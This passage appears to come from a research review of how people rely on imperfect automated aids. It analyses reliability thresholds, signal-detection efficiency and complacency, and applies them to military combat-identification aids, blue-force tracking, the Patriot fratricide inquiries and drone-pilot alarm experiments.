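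Workload probably matters too. In 19 of the FAA comparisons, participants had only the aided task to do, and the aid improved their average performance in every case, including a visual search task where it was only 67% reliable. All the harmful effects occurred when people had several tasks at once. The two studies that found them could have differed from the rest in other ways, but workload is a plausible explanation because a person busy with other tasks can't easily make up for a poor aid by studying the raw data. Wickens and Dixon found that people with unreliable aids tended to protect their performance on the other task.

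When the base rate of targets is low, an aid can be highly reliable overall and still miss most of them. Two studies in the FAA data used aids that were 95% reliable. In the study by Hitchcock and colleagues, the aid caught 40% of targets and improved performance by about half a standard deviation. Targets were so rare that a device that never signaled would also have been about 95% reliable. In the study by St. John and Manes, the aid caught 95% of targets and improved performance by around six standard deviations, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

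The kind of error can matter even when reliability is the same. One of the two flight studies compared two aids that were both 60% reliable. The aid whose errors were all false alarms reduced performance by more than two standard deviations on both measures. The aid whose errors were all misses reduced it by one standard deviation on the first measure and slightly improved it on the second. Across all the experiments, however, Rein and colleagues found no dependable relationship between an aid's false-alarm rate and its benefit. The correlation was −0.41 with all the data and +0.42 after they removed four influential points.

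The FAA wanted a minimum reliability to judge its Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft are due to come too close. Whether the software met the 65% standard depended on how many of the aircraft pairs it had correctly left unflagged were counted. Its reliability was above the whole confidence interval for the crossover if analysts included all of these pairs, and below it if they included none. Analysts can raise the figure just by including pairs that are farther apart, which almost any software would classify correctly. Rein and colleagues concluded that a correct verdict should count only to the extent that it gives the controller useful information.

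### How closely does behavior follow reliability?

These analyses concern performance. Schuler's own meta-analysis looked at dependence, using 22 studies in which people worked on an aided task and another task at the same time. For every 10 percentage points of reliability, the share of verdicts that people followed without checking rose by about 6 points. Schuler also analyzed the two kinds of verdict separately:

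| | For each 10-point rise in | Followed without checking | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an alarm | PPV | +7.4 points | −5.2 points |
| After silence | NPV | +8.9 points | −9.0 points |

The lines for following and checking cross at a PPV of about 70% and an NPV of about 60%. Above these values people more often followed the aid, and below them more often checked. Schuler points out that this is close to Wickens and Dixon's crossover, but that may be a coincidence, because their figure is the overall reliability at which an aid stops being harmful, whereas Schuler's are the predictive values at which two behaviors become equally common. The checking data also came from only three articles for alarms and two for silence.

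Some studies did not record whether people checked, so Schuler could measure only how often their final decisions agreed with the aid. Agreement rose by about 8 points for every 10 points of reliability, but this is not clear evidence of a stronger response, because agreement would rise even if people ignored the aid. A person who is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the aid's, will agree with a 60% reliable aid in 56% of cases and with a 90% reliable aid in 74%, a rise of 6 points for every 10 points of reliability without any dependence on the aid.

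The averages don't show how individuals respond either. A gradual rise could mean that each person follows a better aid somewhat more often, or that more people switch from following almost none of its verdicts to almost all of them. The second possibility would fit the split Schuler and Yang found among their participants.

### How much of an aid's value do people use?

A person can follow a good aid more often than a poor one and still not follow it enough. Bartlett and McCarley tested this in three experiments with just over 100 participants, who imagined they were geologists sorting a mineral into a blue and an orange strain. Each image was a random pattern in which, on average, 52% of the dots were the dominant color. Participants knew the aid was right 93% of the time and learned after each decision whether they had been correct.

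On average, participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but they would have done better by copying the aid. Bartlett and McCarley calculated what each participant's aided d′ would have been under seven ways of combining the participant's judgment with the aid's, treating orange as the target. The table shows how far each prediction was from the actual d′.

| Way of combining the judgments | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
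|---|---|
| Ideal weighting of both sets of evidence | +1.00 |
| Equal weighting of both sets of evidence | +0.92 |
| Two ideal criteria, one for each verdict | +0.69 |
| Answer "target" if either the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
| Always follow whichever is more sensitive | +0.29 |
| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Toss a coin when they disagree | −0.27 |

The first two methods require the aid to show how strong its evidence is. In two of the experiments, the aid displayed this as a number beside its verdict, but people seem to have ignored the number. Their d′ rose by 0.48 and 0.58 in those experiments and by 0.55 in the experiment without the number. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference.

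Participants' overall performance matched what they would have achieved by following the aid in 93% of disagreements, but that rule would have shifted their criterion much further toward the aid's verdict. Two other explanations fitted the data about equally well. One is that people move their criterion in the right direction but only about half as far as they should. The other is that people give in to the aid at random, in a share of disagreements that can vary by person from none to all. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first explanation because it implies that people behave fairly consistently. It also implies that people overrule the aid mainly when they feel sure, which would do less damage than overruling it at random.

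Researchers often summarize such results as efficiency, which compares a person's aided d′ with the best that this person and this aid could achieve together. The ideal value comes from the two-criterion model, using the person's unaided d′ and the aid's hit and false-alarm rates. The usual definition in signal detection theory squares the ratio:

Efficiency = (observed d′ / ideal d′)²

Efficiency is the squared ratio of observed to ideal d′. Because d′ grows with the square root of the number of independent observations, efficiency is roughly the share of the available evidence that the decisions reflect. In the mineral task, the average hit and false-alarm rates correspond to a d′ of 2.0 without the aid and 2.56 with it. The ideal d′ was about 3.26, so efficiency was about 62%.

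*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's ability to tell targets from non-targets, but the 60% aid did not. People used the 60% aid with nearly ideal efficiency, but their efficiency became very low as reliability increased.

Efficiency can fall as aids improve even if people's habits stay the same, so this result does not necessarily mean that people use good aids worse. Suppose a person has an unaided d′ of 2, targets and non-targets are equally common, and the aid favours neither false alarms nor misses.

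| Aid's reliability | Ideal d′ | Efficiency if the person ignores the aid | Efficiency if the person shifts their criterion half as far as they should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.04 | 96% | 99% |
| 85% | 2.64 | 57% | 88% |
| 96% | 3.66 | 30% | 79% |

A 60% reliable aid can improve performance so little that people lose almost nothing by ignoring it, and even those who use it well may show no measurable benefit. Ignoring a 96% reliable aid wastes most of its value. Someone who always shifts their criterion half as far as they should responds more strongly to more reliable aids, but their efficiency still falls as reliability rises.

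Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues also found the largest shortfall with the most reliable aid. They varied the difficulty of the task as well, and their 127 participants fell furthest short of the ideal when the task was hardest. People have more reason to follow the aid on a hard task, because their own evidence is less informative. The researchers concluded that people do not increase their dependence enough when the aid improves or the task gets harder.

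The pattern seen with colored dots also appears in face matching. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalyzed five experiments in which people matched faces with the help of facial recognition software. The aided participants consistently did worse than the software alone, and their results were closest to those of the least efficient models. People can combine judgments better than this, since *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that pairs of people were substantially more efficient than people working with an aid whose d′ was 3.

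*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) is an apparent exception. Students searched images of subway passengers' bags for weapons and other forbidden items, with an aid that displayed either "Danger" or "Safe". Their d′ exceeded the aid's own by about 70% when the aid was 70% reliable, 41% when it was 80% reliable and 11% when it was 90% reliable. Even an ideal user has less to add to a better aid, so the shrinking advantage doesn't show that students used the better aids less well. It is more surprising that they beat the aid at every level of reliability. However, there were only six participants per level, and Zhou excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, which is the outcome other researchers keep finding. When the 90% reliable aid used four levels of warning instead of two, participants' average d′ was 1.87, well below the aid's 2.56.

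### What happens when reliability changes?

All these aids had a fixed reliability. In practice, developers update software and conditions change, so people have to keep revising their opinion of an aid. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), gave people an aid for a color-judgment task and changed its reliability over 300 trials. When reliability fell from 100% to 50%, trust started high and declined. Trust also declined when reliability rose from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100% and trust increased.

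An aid that is right half the time in a two-choice task is useless, and people who stop paying attention to it may not notice when it improves. Rittenberg and colleagues recommend that people start using an aid only once it is reliable enough. Their experiments measured trust, which does not always predict use, but Schuler describes similar results for behavior. In experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, people classified vessels with an aid whose reliability switched between 55% and 95%. They increased their use of it slowly when it improved and cut back more sharply when it got worse. In a later experiment with aids that were 60% or 90% reliable, people used the aid too little at first and were slow to adjust.

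Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. Suppose a person knows that an aid is either 95% or 55% reliable and learns after each case whether it was right. A correct verdict is 1.7 times as likely from the better aid (0.95/0.55), but an error is 9 times as likely from the worse one (0.45/0.05). One error therefore cancels out about four correct verdicts. But 19 correct verdicts and one error would still favor the better aid by more than 3,000 to 1, so a person who remains doubtful for much longer is updating too slowly. The calculation is less clear-cut if reliability might change again, because the person must then decide how much weight to give older cases.

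People's trust in an aid also depends on which cases it gets wrong. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with an aid that erred either only on difficult images or on easy ones too. Those who saw it fail on easy images trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult ones, and they performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

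An aid's mistakes do the least harm where a person can spot them. Suppose 80 of 100 cases are easy and 20 are hard. A person gets all the easy ones right and half of the hard ones by guessing, for a total of 90. One aid does the same. Another gets 10 easy cases wrong but all the hard ones right. Both aids are 90% reliable, but only the second can help, because the person could handle the easy cases alone, follow the aid on the hard ones and get all 100 right. The person loses this whole benefit if the aid's obvious mistakes lead them to reject its advice on the hard cases. That reaction is natural, since people who fail on easy cases usually do even worse on hard ones.

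### Complacency

When an aid is highly reliable, people may stop looking for errors. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish two forms of this problem, both of which can appear when an aid first fails after a long run of correct performance. They call it automation bias when a person follows the aid's wrong advice, and complacency when a person doesn't notice that the aid failed to give advice it should have given.

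*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, is the classic study of how an aid's reliability affects how well people monitor it. Participants in a simulated cockpit controlled the aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They detected about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. When they had only the gauges to watch, they missed very few failures. People therefore seem to become complacent when an aid is predictable and something else needs their attention.

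Missing an aid's failure doesn't prove that someone was checking too little, because checking a very reliable aid can take more effort than catching its errors is worth. To show that people are complacent, in the sense of checking too little, researchers have to show that more checking would have been worth the effort.

People also learn little about rare errors from experience. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases, about 82% of people would see no error in their first 200 cases, and they could not tell it from a perfect aid based on those cases alone. Schuler describes an experiment in which researchers varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed. People became more inclined to follow the aid uncritically as they gained experience with it, but its errors affected them more than its correct performance did.

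People can give a good aid too little weight and also become complacent about it, because the weight they give its verdict is separate from the effort they put into examining the case themselves. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) observed both tendencies in an online experiment where people checked facts with the help of AI predictions. Participants gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment and to a lesser extent because they underestimated the AI. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in this experiment was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, who would see its prediction. Showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases.

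## What do experiments on combat identification aids show?

Friendly fire killed 35 Americans and wounded 72 in the 1991 Gulf War, and the US Army then began developing electronic aids to tell a shooter whether a target was on the same side. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) describes the infantry version. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a coded laser query toward the target. If the target is a friend with working equipment, a transponder on the target's helmet recognizes the code and replies by radio, and the shooter gets the result "friend". Without a valid reply, the result is "unknown". The vehicle version works on the same principle. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) gives its range as 150 to 5,500 meters between ground vehicles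 and its response time as less than a second.

A "friend" result is almost certainly correct when the equipment works, because an enemy would need to forge the reply or capture a transponder. An "unknown" result is ambiguous, because civilians, allies without transponders and friends with dead batteries also send no valid reply. If the aid's task is to detect enemies, it misses hardly any, and nearly all its errors are false alarms. An earlier army estimate put the infantry hardware's reliability near 99%, but that figure leaves out friends who have no transponder.

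The PPV of "unknown" depends on who is nearby as well as on the equipment. The table shows the PPV for groups of 100 people, assuming that no enemy can forge a reply.

| People nearby | Friends with working transponders | "Unknown" results that are enemies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 enemies, 50 friends | 99% | 99% |
| 50 enemies, 50 friends | 60% | 71% |
| 10 enemies, 90 friends | 99% | 92% |
| 10 enemies, 90 friends | 60% | 22% |
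| 10 enemies, 60 friends, 30 civilians | 99% | 25% |

A soldier who learns on a training range that "unknown" nearly always means "enemy" could therefore be wrong three times out of four in a village, even with the same device working as designed.

### Soldiers firing live ammunition

Kogler tested a simulated interrogator with 12 military police soldiers on an outdoor firing range. In each run, ten "threat" targets in tiger-stripe camouflage and five "friends" in the standard army pattern popped up 75 to 200 meters away for three to four seconds each. The soldiers were told to shoot threats on sight and to minimize shots at friends. They pressed a switch on the rifle to query a target and heard the result in a headset.

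Each soldier completed nine runs, some with no aid, some with an aid that recognized all five friends, and some with an aid that recognized only three of the five. They wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, with the darkest roughly equivalent to dusk. Before each run, Kogler told them how reliable the aid was. He called the weaker version 60% reliable, meaning that it recognized 60% of friends. However, 87% of all its verdicts were correct, because it also correctly returned "unknown" for all ten threats.

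The table gives the share of friends that the soldiers shot, calculated from the counts for individual soldiers.

| Light through goggles | No aid | Aid recognizes 3 of 5 friends | Same aid, counting only unrecognized friends | Aid recognizes all friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | 15% | 38% | 0% |
| 10% | 37% | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 2% | 68% | 28% | 71% | 0% |

Kogler concluded that soldiers with poor vision had misused the weaker aid by relying on it too heavily and shooting friends that it failed to recognize. The soldiers' reports seem to support this. After each run with an aid, they estimated how much they had relied on their eyes and how much on the aid. On average, they put the share for their eyes at a little over half with the clearest goggles and less than a fifth with the darkest.

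The shooting data suggest a different explanation, that soldiers using the weaker aid would probably have shot most of the same friends without it. Nobody shot any of the 180 friends that the perfect aid identified. With the weaker aid, nobody shot more than two friends in a run, which is the number it failed to recognize. It is therefore reasonable to assume that they shot only friends it had called "unknown". On that assumption, they shot 53% of the unrecognized friends, compared with 46% of friends when they had no aid. The difference could easily be due to chance, although with so few soldiers the data do not rule out a real increase of around 20 percentage points.

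An ideal user would have responded more strongly to "unknown" than the soldiers did. Without an aid, the odds that a target was a threat were 2 to 1. After an "unknown" from the weaker aid they were 5 to 1, because only two of the twelve targets it labeled "unknown" were friends. Pooling the data for all soldiers and goggles gives a d′ of about 1.2 without the aid, so the ideal criterion would have fallen by about 0.75, however serious the soldiers considered each error. Their actual criterion fell by only about 0.1. This estimate is rough because it ignores differences between soldiers, but it gives no sign that they complied too much with "unknown". Almost all of the benefit came from the "friend" results. Even the weaker aid reduced the share of friends shot from 46% to 21%.

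The aid did not appear to slow the soldiers down. Querying a target took 1.9 seconds on average, but soldiers fired at threats after 3.3 seconds with the aid and 3.4 seconds without it. Targets disappeared after three or four seconds, so slower shots would not have been recorded, but the soldiers did not miss significantly more threats when they had the aid. However, the range had no civilians, so "unknown" was always strong evidence of a threat.

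### Searching for hidden soldiers

The best-known experiments on misuse and disuse in this field used a different kind of aid, which searched images for soldiers. In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001) showed students slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, for about three-quarters of a second each and asked them whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students worked with or without an aid that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. On average they made errors on 27% of the slides where the aid was wrong, which the researchers counted as misuse, and on 13% of those where it was right, which they counted as disuse. Misuse was more common at every level of reliability.

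These are error rates within two groups of slides, and the groups differ greatly in size. If the same rates applied at each level of reliability, the totals for 10,000 slides would be:

| Aid's reliability | Errors when the aid was wrong | Errors when the aid was right | Total errors | Errors from always copying the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,080 | 780 | 1,860 | 4,000 |
| 75% | 675 | 975 | 1,650 | 2,500 |
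| 90% | 270 | 1,170 | 1,440 | 1,000 |

With the 90% reliable aid, students would have made over four times as many errors by going against correct advice as by following wrong advice, and they would have done better to follow the aid every time. Their behavior therefore looks like misuse when one compares rates, but like disuse when one counts errors.

The two rates also allow an estimate of how strongly the aid influenced the students. If the aid's errors were unrelated to how hard a slide was, and students gave in to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, chosen at random, then error rates of 27% and 13% imply that students would have been wrong on about 15% of slides alone and gave in to the aid in only 14% of disagreements. If the aid tended to be wrong on slides that students also found difficult, its influence was even smaller. Giving in this often is too much with a 60% reliable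 aid and far too little with a 90% reliable one. The problem was that students did not adjust to the aid's reliability, which agrees with Kogler's summary of the study.

In later experiments, Dzindolet's group showed students the aid's verdict only after they had given their own answer. At the end, students chose whether a reward would depend on their own answers or the aid's. Most chose their own even when the aid had been more accurate, including 83% of participants in one study. This seems to be the opposite of the earlier result, and timing may explain the difference. People who see the aid's verdict before deciding may accept it to save effort. After they have answered, the verdict can no longer replace their own search, and they may think the aid is wrong when it disagrees with them.

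The two sets of experiments do not test this explanation, because they differ in much more than timing. The earlier set measured errors on individual slides. In the later set, students made a single choice between having their own answers or the aid's count, so they could not use their own on easy slides and the aid's on hard ones. Those who chose their own answers may also have wanted to control their reward, or remembered a few slides on which the aid had missed an obvious soldier. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found that such obvious errors particularly damage trust.

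Timing may not be needed to explain the contrast. Students who give in to an aid in about one disagreement in seven already trust themselves much more than the aid, so it would not be surprising if most of them also chose their own answers at the end. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to use the same slides and aid, randomize whether the aid's verdict came before or after a first answer, and let everyone give a final answer. If early advice makes people search less carefully, it should increase their errors when the aid is wrong and reduce them when it is right. Interrogators give their result before the soldier fires, so the experiments with early advice resemble their use more closely.

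### Belief, trust and dependence

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied an aid modeled on the rifle-mounted interrogator. Their 24 participants completed a simulated identification task with and without it. Each used the aid at different levels of reliability, and the researchers told half the participants what those levels were.

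The researchers thought earlier experiments had not measured dependence clearly enough. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the closing report of the Canadian military project that included this work, explains the measure they developed. They compared each participant's criterion with the best criterion for that aid, given how common enemies were and how serious each type of error was. A participant whose criterion shifted too far toward the aid's identification was over-relying on it, and one whose criterion shifted too little was under-relying.

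For example, suppose that "unknown" means "enemy" 67% of the time with one aid and 80% of the time with another, so the odds that the target is an enemy are about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If both errors are equally bad, a person with a d′ of 1.5 should have a criterion of about −0.46 after an "unknown" from the first aid and −0.92 after one from the second. A person who uses −0.46 with both relies on the first aid the right amount but too little on the second.

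Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their criterion to it more appropriately than those who did not. People who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and people who trusted it more tended to depend on it more. But belief about reliability did not correlate significantly with dependence. The researchers interpreted this to mean that belief affects behavior only by changing trust.

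A sample of 24 is too small to establish this. If each participant contributes one value to a correlation, a result near zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.4 in either direction. The interpretation also doesn't predict a zero correlation between belief and dependence. Suppose that belief correlates with trust at 0.5, trust correlates with dependence at 0.5, and belief affects dependence only through trust. Belief and dependence should then correlate at 0.25, but a study with 24 people would find a correlation of that size significant only about one time in five. The pattern Wang and colleagues found would be unsurprising if trust linked belief with dependence, but also if belief had a modest direct effect.

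The comparison between informed and uninformed participants is also imprecise. With 12 people in each group, a simple comparison of averages has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about one standard deviation. Experiments this small often overestimate the size of any significant effect they find. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that knowing the aid's reliability helped in this task, but a poor estimate of how much.

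In a follow-up experiment, the Canadian project varied how participants activated the aid and how it gave feedback. According to Bryant, these changes affected trust but generally not dependence. Ranes and colleagues likewise found that trust did not predict use among 17 military aviators. The correlation in the first experiment might still be real, because people who differ in trust may differ in other ways that affect their behavior. But a design change that raises trust ratings will not necessarily change what people do. A third experiment in the project compared ways of displaying reliability.

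### A map of friendly positions that lags behind

An interrogator checks whether one target is a friend. Blue-force tracking instead gives each soldier a map with the positions of all friendly troops. Bryant and Smith compared the two in a first-person video game modified for research. Their 24 volunteers guarded a checkpoint and had to shoot enemies but not friends as figures crossed the scene one at a time. Friends and enemies differed in uniform, weapon, posture and whether they were aiming. The participants had no aid in one condition, an interrogator with a light that turned blue for a friend in another, and a handheld map with blue dots that they could call up in a third.

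Participants shot a larger share of enemies and a smaller share of friends when they had either aid, the map or the interrogator. Bryant and Smith found no significant difference between the aids in hits, false alarms or d′. But participants were more willing to shoot with the map than with the interrogator, perhaps because they took an empty spot on the map as good evidence that the figure there was an enemy.

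That inference is safe only if the map is up to date. Bryant and Smith ran a second experiment with another 24 volunteers and discarded the data from one of them. The map showed current positions in the first and last blocks of trials and positions from 10 seconds earlier in the two middle blocks. The delay significantly increased the share of friends that participants shot, while they still shot more than 90% of enemies. In 10 seconds, a friend walking at 1.4 meters per second would move 14 meters, which could easily put them where the map showed nobody.

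Participants did not know about the delay in the first of the two middle blocks. Bryant and Smith told them about it before the second, but participants still shot friends about as often. To read the map correctly, they had to work out where each dot had gone in the past 10 seconds while also watching the figure in view. They may not have been able to do this, though they could still have ignored the map or demanded stronger visual evidence before shooting. The block with the warning always came second, so they may also have been continuing a habit from the first. The experiment shows that this warning, given at that point, did not solve the problem, but people might still be able to learn to allow for a delay.

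Bryant and Smith concluded that the delay changed people's readiness to shoot but not their sensitivity, because d′ did not differ significantly between blocks. This conclusion is doubtful, because d′ must fall if people shoot more friends and no more enemies. Either the delay reduced sensitivity and the experiment was too small to detect it, or participants also shot slightly more enemies. The difference in hit rates between blocks was close to significant.

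Volunteers in earlier pilot studies had been very reluctant to shoot, so Bryant and Smith encouraged these participants to shoot by telling them that the enemies were on their way to attack an orphanage. The comparison between blocks is still fair, but the frequency of friendly fire in the game is a poor guide to its frequency in combat. The interrogator always worked in these experiments, so they provide no evidence that interrogators are more dependable than maps. Real delays can be much longer than 10 seconds. Bryant and Smith write that the tracking systems of the time typically lagged by several minutes.

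Researchers in the Canadian project planned to test their theories in a military exercise, but Bryant reports that they canceled the test because they could not find an exercise with enough experimental control. Organizers did not want to change exercises they had designed for training. At one exercise the researchers considered, in Florida in 2008, the forward air controllers, who make many of the key identification decisions, were helping to run the event and so produced no data.

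### What the Patriot inquiries established

Investigations of real incidents provide evidence from situations with real stakes, but they cannot compare outcomes with and without an aid. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado on March 23 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing three airmen. The Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can recommend or carry out an attack. It also sends aircraft an electronic identification query, and a missing reply is as ambiguous as an "unknown" from an identification aid on an infantry rifle.

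The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because the criteria for this class were very broad. The Patriot received no valid reply from the Tornado, most likely because its transponder had lost power. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and believed they were under attack.

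The board also examined the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on recognizing general kinds of threat and spent too little time on threats specific to Iraq and on identifying false alarms. The board thought the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile, so the outcome alone does not show that firing was unreasonable given the information they had.

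In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about the Patriot in general. It found that the system was largely automatic, that crews learned to trust the software, and that electronic identification had performed poorly, a weakness already known from exercises. It recommended giving operators more control. The task force also described the base rate, with coalition aircraft flying about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights per missile. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very small false-alarm rate could produce a fatal error.

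These inquiries established that the software misclassified aircraft, that identification failed, and that training encouraged crews to follow the system. They did not measure how much the crews' decisions depended on the system's classifications. One cannot calculate the PPV of a Patriot warning from the nine missiles and two aircraft, because crews did not fire every time the system reported a threat. A crew with no aid but the same expectation of attack might also have fired. In an experiment Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists identified figures in a simulated village. They were slightly more likely to mistake friends or neutral figures for enemies in blocks of trials where the instructions led them to expect a threat.

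John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's response to the shootdowns, went further in *Patriot Wars* (2017), arguing that the Army and its crews had trusted the automation uncritically. That is an expert's plausible interpretation of the findings about training, not a measurement. In the F/A-18 case, the crew may not have decided to accept the system's classification. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the Patriot, which was in automatic mode, then fired at a false missile track. If so, the crew misjudged what the system would do next, rather than giving its classification too much weight.

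In a more recent case, on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook US Navy jets over the Red Sea for incoming missiles and shot one down. Both aviators ejected. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong in light of all the information available. It criticized the captain's grasp of the situation and the crew's training and teamwork, and described problems with the equipment for identifying aircraft and sharing their positions. The aids failed to provide information that would have corrected the mistake, but people on the ship also had other evidence that they did not put together. Overreliance on automation would therefore be an incomplete explanation.

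### Aids that recognize targets by sight

Armies are adding software that uses AI to find and label people and vehicles in camera images. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, an occasional paper published by the Australian Army's research center, points out that there is little empirical evidence for the assumption that such labels will reduce errors on the battlefield. Monfort tested augmented-reality cues for the US Army and found that unreliable cues harmed performance in ways that depended on the type of error, and that they affected only some parts of the task.

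The results for interrogators may not carry over to image-recognition software. An interrogator receives a reply from the friend's own equipment, so it can work in smoke or darkness. Image-recognition software relies on appearance, as the soldier does, and camouflage or poor light may cause errors in both. Its advice could then be least reliable when the soldier most needs it. The software can also label someone an enemy, which an interrogator never does. In Kogler's experiment, "unknown" barely changed the soldiers' readiness to shoot. An "enemy" label might change it much more, and experimenters would need to test this with armed civilians and unfamiliar allies among the targets, as well as clearly marked friends and foes.

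## Do false alarms and misses change behaviour in different ways?

Moving an aid's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so it matters whether people react differently to the two. Meyer's analysis implies that false alarms should reduce only compliance, and that misses should reduce only reliance in the narrow sense. If an aid often gives false alarms, people would respond slowly to its alarms or disregard them, but would not watch the raw data between alarms. If it often misses, they would respond promptly to its alarms but keep watching the raw data during silence, which would take attention from their other work.

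This prediction is exact only for an aid that makes a single kind of error. Suppose half of all cases are targets and an aid has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, so its PPV and NPV are both 90%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 50% and the hit rate stays the same, the PPV falls to 64% and the NPV to 83%. The aid misses as many targets as before but is correctly silent less often, so misses make up a larger share of its silences. A sensible user would then trust its silence a little less too. If the aid never misses a target, the NPV stays at 100% however many false alarms it gives, and any loss of narrow reliance needs another explanation.

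### Drone pilots and their gauges

Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested the prediction in an experiment published in 2006. Pilots steered a simulated drone along a route, searched the ground for targets and watched four gauges for system failures, with an alarm to help them. The gauges had green and red zones, so pilots could check one at a glance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports that more misses affected only narrow reliance, while more false alarms seemed to affect both responses. The evidence for the effect of false alarms was weak, because the experiment measured performance on the other tasks imprecisely and pilots typically met only two or three errors of the main kind.

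*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), a follow-up, recorded where pilots looked. The researchers divided 39 student pilots into four groups: one with no alarm, one with a perfect alarm, one with an alarm prone to false alarms, and one with an alarm prone to misses. Over ten system failures, the false-alarm-prone version gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the miss-prone version missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers called both versions 60% reliable, apparently by comparing the four errors with the ten failures. That figure leaves out the long periods when nothing was wrong and the alarm was correctly silent.

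| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time on the gauges, calm periods | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Viewing time on the ground image, calm periods | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Delay before first look at the gauges, busy periods | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected, busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The delay is measured from the alarm, or from the failure for pilots who had no alarm. Most of these figures fit the prediction. Pilots with the miss-prone alarm watched the gauges more than anyone else but looked at them as promptly after an alarm as pilots with the perfect alarm. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm took about four times as long to look. In calm periods every group detected every failure, but in busy periods pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm detected fewer than half, far fewer than pilots who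 had no alarm.

Pilots with the false-alarm-prone version spent about twice as much time looking at the gauges in calm periods as those with the perfect one, which does not fit the pattern. Wickens and colleagues suggested that false alarms had made them distrust the alarm in general. But this alarm also missed one failure in ten, and the researchers had told the pilots only that it was imperfect and which kind of error was more common. Some watching was reasonable, so the experiment cannot show how much of it the false alarms caused.

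The researchers also estimated that pilots who had experienced false alarms examined the gauges for an extra 7.5 seconds before responding. They got this figure by comparing the increase in response time with the increase in the delay before the first look. The estimate is rough because the two measures may not cover the same failures. Pilots without an alarm took 19 seconds on average to look at the gauges but only 11.5 seconds to respond, which would be impossible if both averages came from the same events.

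### An experiment with many more errors

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley designed their own experiment to give a clearer answer, and published it in *Human Factors* in 2007, after the 2006 technical report. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor on target while they monitored a single gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each 30-second trial began with a new safe value and permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, and the students had to work out whether the needle had left that range. It did in half of the trials.

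Each student completed 80 trials after some practice. A quarter of them had no aid, and a quarter had a perfect aid that spoke a word when the gauge went out of range. The rest had one of two imperfect aids, each right in 48 of the 80 trials. The false-alarm-prone aid gave 40 hits, 32 false alarms and 8 correct rejections, so its PPV was 56% and its NPV was 100%. The miss-prone aid gave 8 hits, 32 misses and 40 correct rejections, so its PPV was 100% and its NPV was 56%. Students knew which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether they had answered correctly.

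| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time, failures the aid signaled | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Tracking error before any failure or alarm | 98 | 131 | 243 | 182 |

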